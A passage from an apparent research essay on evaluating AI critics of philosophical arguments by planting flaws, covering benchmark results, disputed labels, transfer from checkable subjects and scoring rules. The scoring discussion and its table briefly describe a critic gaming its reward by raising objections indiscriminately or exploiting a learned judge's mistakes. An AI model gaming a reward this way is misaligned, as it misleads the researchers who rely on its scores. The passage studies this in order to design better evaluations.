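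A model then read the original and the altered proposal and chose the sounder one. Ebadian and colleagues assumed only that the edit had made the proposal worse, not that the original was perfect. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When models chose the flawed version, they sometimes defended it because it followed common practice or described its procedure in more detail. A critic of philosophy with the same habits would favour popular premises and confident prose.

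Some models chose the original in one order but not the other. Ebadian and colleagues checked whether correct choices were lucky guesses by giving another model the explanation and the hidden description of the flaw. The planted flaw was identified in 92.0% of these explanations from Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% of those from the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If a model's explanation matches the recorded flaw, that is good evidence that the model chose the original for that reason. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the explanation may identify a different flaw that is also real. This ambiguity did not affect the main scores in *Tampered ML*, which depended only on the model's choice, but it would matter a great deal if a critic's reward depended on the match.

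The planted flaws were not always clear either. People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed a sample, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the pairs are valid. In most of the doubtful pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment worse. They saw the edit as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a concern that depended on unstated assumptions. Xi and colleagues found that, of 118 errors planted in scientific papers and checked by people, 8 were invalid. These only restated an assumption, described a simplification differently, or drew attention to a known limitation.

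The doubtful pairs were also concentrated among the difficult ones. Reviewers judged a pair valid only 66% of the time when all three of the strongest models in an earlier round had failed on it, compared with 93% when at least two had succeeded. These figures are rough, because the reviewers knew that one version contained a planted flaw and only one person reviewed each pair. Still, they suggest that selecting hard items also brings in disputed labels, and that removing disputed labels makes the test easier. Philosophers would probably face this tradeoff more often, because they have more disputes.

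### Whether skill carries over from checkable subjects

If researchers cannot certify enough premise flaws in philosophy, a critic might still learn to find them by practising on subjects where answers can be checked. Writers on AI and philosophy disagree about how well this would work.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes researcher Carl Shulman's ambitious version of the idea. Developers would build several highly capable AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about cases, and others to simple theories. The developers would test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to whichever did best.

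The main argument for expecting this to work is that something similar happened with people. Evolution favoured a general ability to reason, which people later used to do philosophy, even though their ancestors were not selected for giving the right answer to Newcomb's problem.

Bentham's Bulldog also gives a reason for doubt. Careful reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more consistent, so someone with the wrong starting points remains wrong. If so, practice in mathematics would help a critic find contradictions and invalid steps, which researchers can already plant, but would not help it find false premises.

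Readers discussed the objection in comments at Forethought, the research organisation that published the post. One suggested adjusting for the differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects, and also asking whether the norms an AI system follows are plausible in themselves. Another reader proposed testing the systems on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. The first reader replied that this doesn't settle how to decide which answers are right. The proposal would also bring back the original skew, because the questions people are confident about are a small and unusual part of philosophy.

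In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that rely on argument. Long-range forecasters can practise on shorter forecasts and learn from the results. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get such feedback. They can see which views become popular, but a view can be popular without being correct.

Even so, Carlsmith expects related skills to help, including logic and mathematics, lawyers' analytic reasoning, and the calibration and humility of good forecasters. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may extend ordinary clear thinking, logical constraints, and habits that have worked elsewhere, such as a preference for simple theories.

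Carlsmith also separates the ability to do philosophy well from the disposition to do it. Advanced AI systems will probably have the ability, so getting them to use it is the harder problem. The results for o4-mini illustrate the difference on a small scale. A critic might learn from science or law how to question assumptions, then stop using that skill if its training punishes objections to philosophical premises.

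How much carries over to philosophy probably depends on the kind of objection. Looking for a counterexample is much the same in mathematics and in ethics, so a critic that has learned to test general claims against extreme cases could notice that "we ought to prevent anything very bad, whatever it sacrifices" would require killing two people to save one. It could also learn from medicine or law to ask whether a word has changed meaning, or whether the evidence supports so general a claim.

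Other objections depend on a judgment that training on subjects with checkable answers doesn't directly teach. A critic may construct the case of the woman with the device by analogy with counterexamples in mathematics, but it still has to judge whether she is responsible, and no later observation will correct that judgment. Some misleading moves may also occur mainly in philosophy. That would be a problem for proposals like Davidson's to use AI to strengthen people's defences against manipulation by AI, if the systems learn to recognise manipulation from other subjects.

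Unhelpful habits could carry over too. A mathematics problem normally asks the solver to accept its premises, and a code reviewer normally accepts the customer's specification. A critic with years of such practice may accept an essay's premises as well.

The available results do not settle the matter. Training on the symbolic problems of ArgGYM produced only small gains on ordinary-language tests, which is evidence against easy transfer from one narrow task. Newer and larger general-purpose models were better than older ones at rating philosophical critiques, but developers train models on so many kinds of text that the improvement may not come from training on checkable subjects.

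### Correcting the skew

One remedy is to plant the same flaw on both sides of a dispute. For example, one essay might argue that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and another that it does not. The tamperer deletes the defence of the central claim from each essay and records that the claim has no support. Philosophers on either side can confirm both labels.

Suppose a critic reports the missing support in 80% of the essays that assert the requirement and 30% of those that deny it. This difference suggests that the critic is applying its own view of responsibility, but its average of 55% doesn't show the difference. If researchers give credit only when the critic catches the flaw in both essays of a pair, it can score at most 30%. This rule encourages the critic to treat the two sides alike. But it corrects only part of the skew, because the critic would learn to ask for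 reasons, not to find good reasons against a premise.

Another option is to label a premise "disputed" instead of "false". People who accept the premise and people who reject it can agree on this label, so researchers could use many premises they would otherwise discard. But the label applies to almost everything. Both premises of the free will argument are disputed, for example, and a critic could write "this premise is disputed" beside every line of every essay and usually be right without helping the reader.

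The critic should therefore have to explain the dispute. For the free will argument, the record could list the case of the woman with the device as an objection to premise 1, and the reading of "could have done otherwise" as "would have if she had chosen to" as an objection to premise 2. Defenders of the argument can accept that these objections are serious without accepting that they succeed. A critic would earn credit for explaining one of them accurately. But it could do this from memory, and a new objection would not be on the list.

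Researchers need to score unlisted objections separately from the planted flaws. How these objections affect training depends on the score they receive. In the invented example, a critic that raises one premise objection in each of the 32 arguments can match the record 5 times, leaving 27 unlisted objections. The last row assumes that experts rate these 27 from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.4.

| Treatment of the 27 other objections | Total score | Likely effect |
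|---|---|---|
| Each loses a point | 5 − 27 = −22 | The critic stops challenging disputed premises |
| Each counts for nothing | 5 | The critic objects to everything in case something matches |
| Each earns its rating | 5 + (27 × 0.4) = 15.8 | The critic tries to raise objections that experts respect |

The middle row resembles the rule that Xi and colleagues used. A model could submit up to ten passages and succeeded if any of them matched the planted error, with no penalty for wrong guesses. GPT-5 succeeded about twice as often with ten passages as with its first three. A limit of ten still restricts guessing in a long paper, but ten objections could cover every line of a four-line argument twice, so researchers would need a much lower limit there.

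Ratings avoid both the penalty and the free guesses, but they also need a limit on the number of objections, since even a weak objection may get some credit. At the 5 to 15 minutes that LMCA raters spent on a short critique, one expert would need about 17 to 50 hours to rate 200 objections. That is manageable for a test, but training a critic may involve far more objections. A judge trained on expert ratings could score the rest, but the critic might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

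Researchers should also report the ratings separately from the share of planted flaws that the critic caught. The ratings depend on who the experts are, while the share caught has a firm basis when the flaws are undisputed. Averaging the two would hide that difference.

Another way to avoid punishing objections to premises is to have the critic compare two versions of an essay, as Ebadian and colleagues did with research proposals. If both versions of the free will argument contain premise 1, the critic's opinion of that premise gives it no reason to prefer either version, so it has to consider the step that the tamperer changed. But readers usually have only one essay, and models were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they rated each research proposal on its own than when they compared proposals directly. Comparison also doesn't teach the critic to challenge shared premises well.

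An experiment could measure how much harm the skew does. Researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same essays with undisputed planted flaws. For one copy, any objection that didn't match a planted flaw would count as a false alarm, while for the other, experts would rate those objections. Both copies and the original model would then criticize new, unaltered essays, and philosophers on opposite sides of each dispute would rate the objections without knowing which model wrote them.

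If the first copy raised fewer strong objections to premises than the original model, training had suppressed a useful ability. If it raised about as many, the 79% in the invented example would still be a misleading score, but researchers could train critics on undisputed flaws with less concern that the critics would stop raising such objections.
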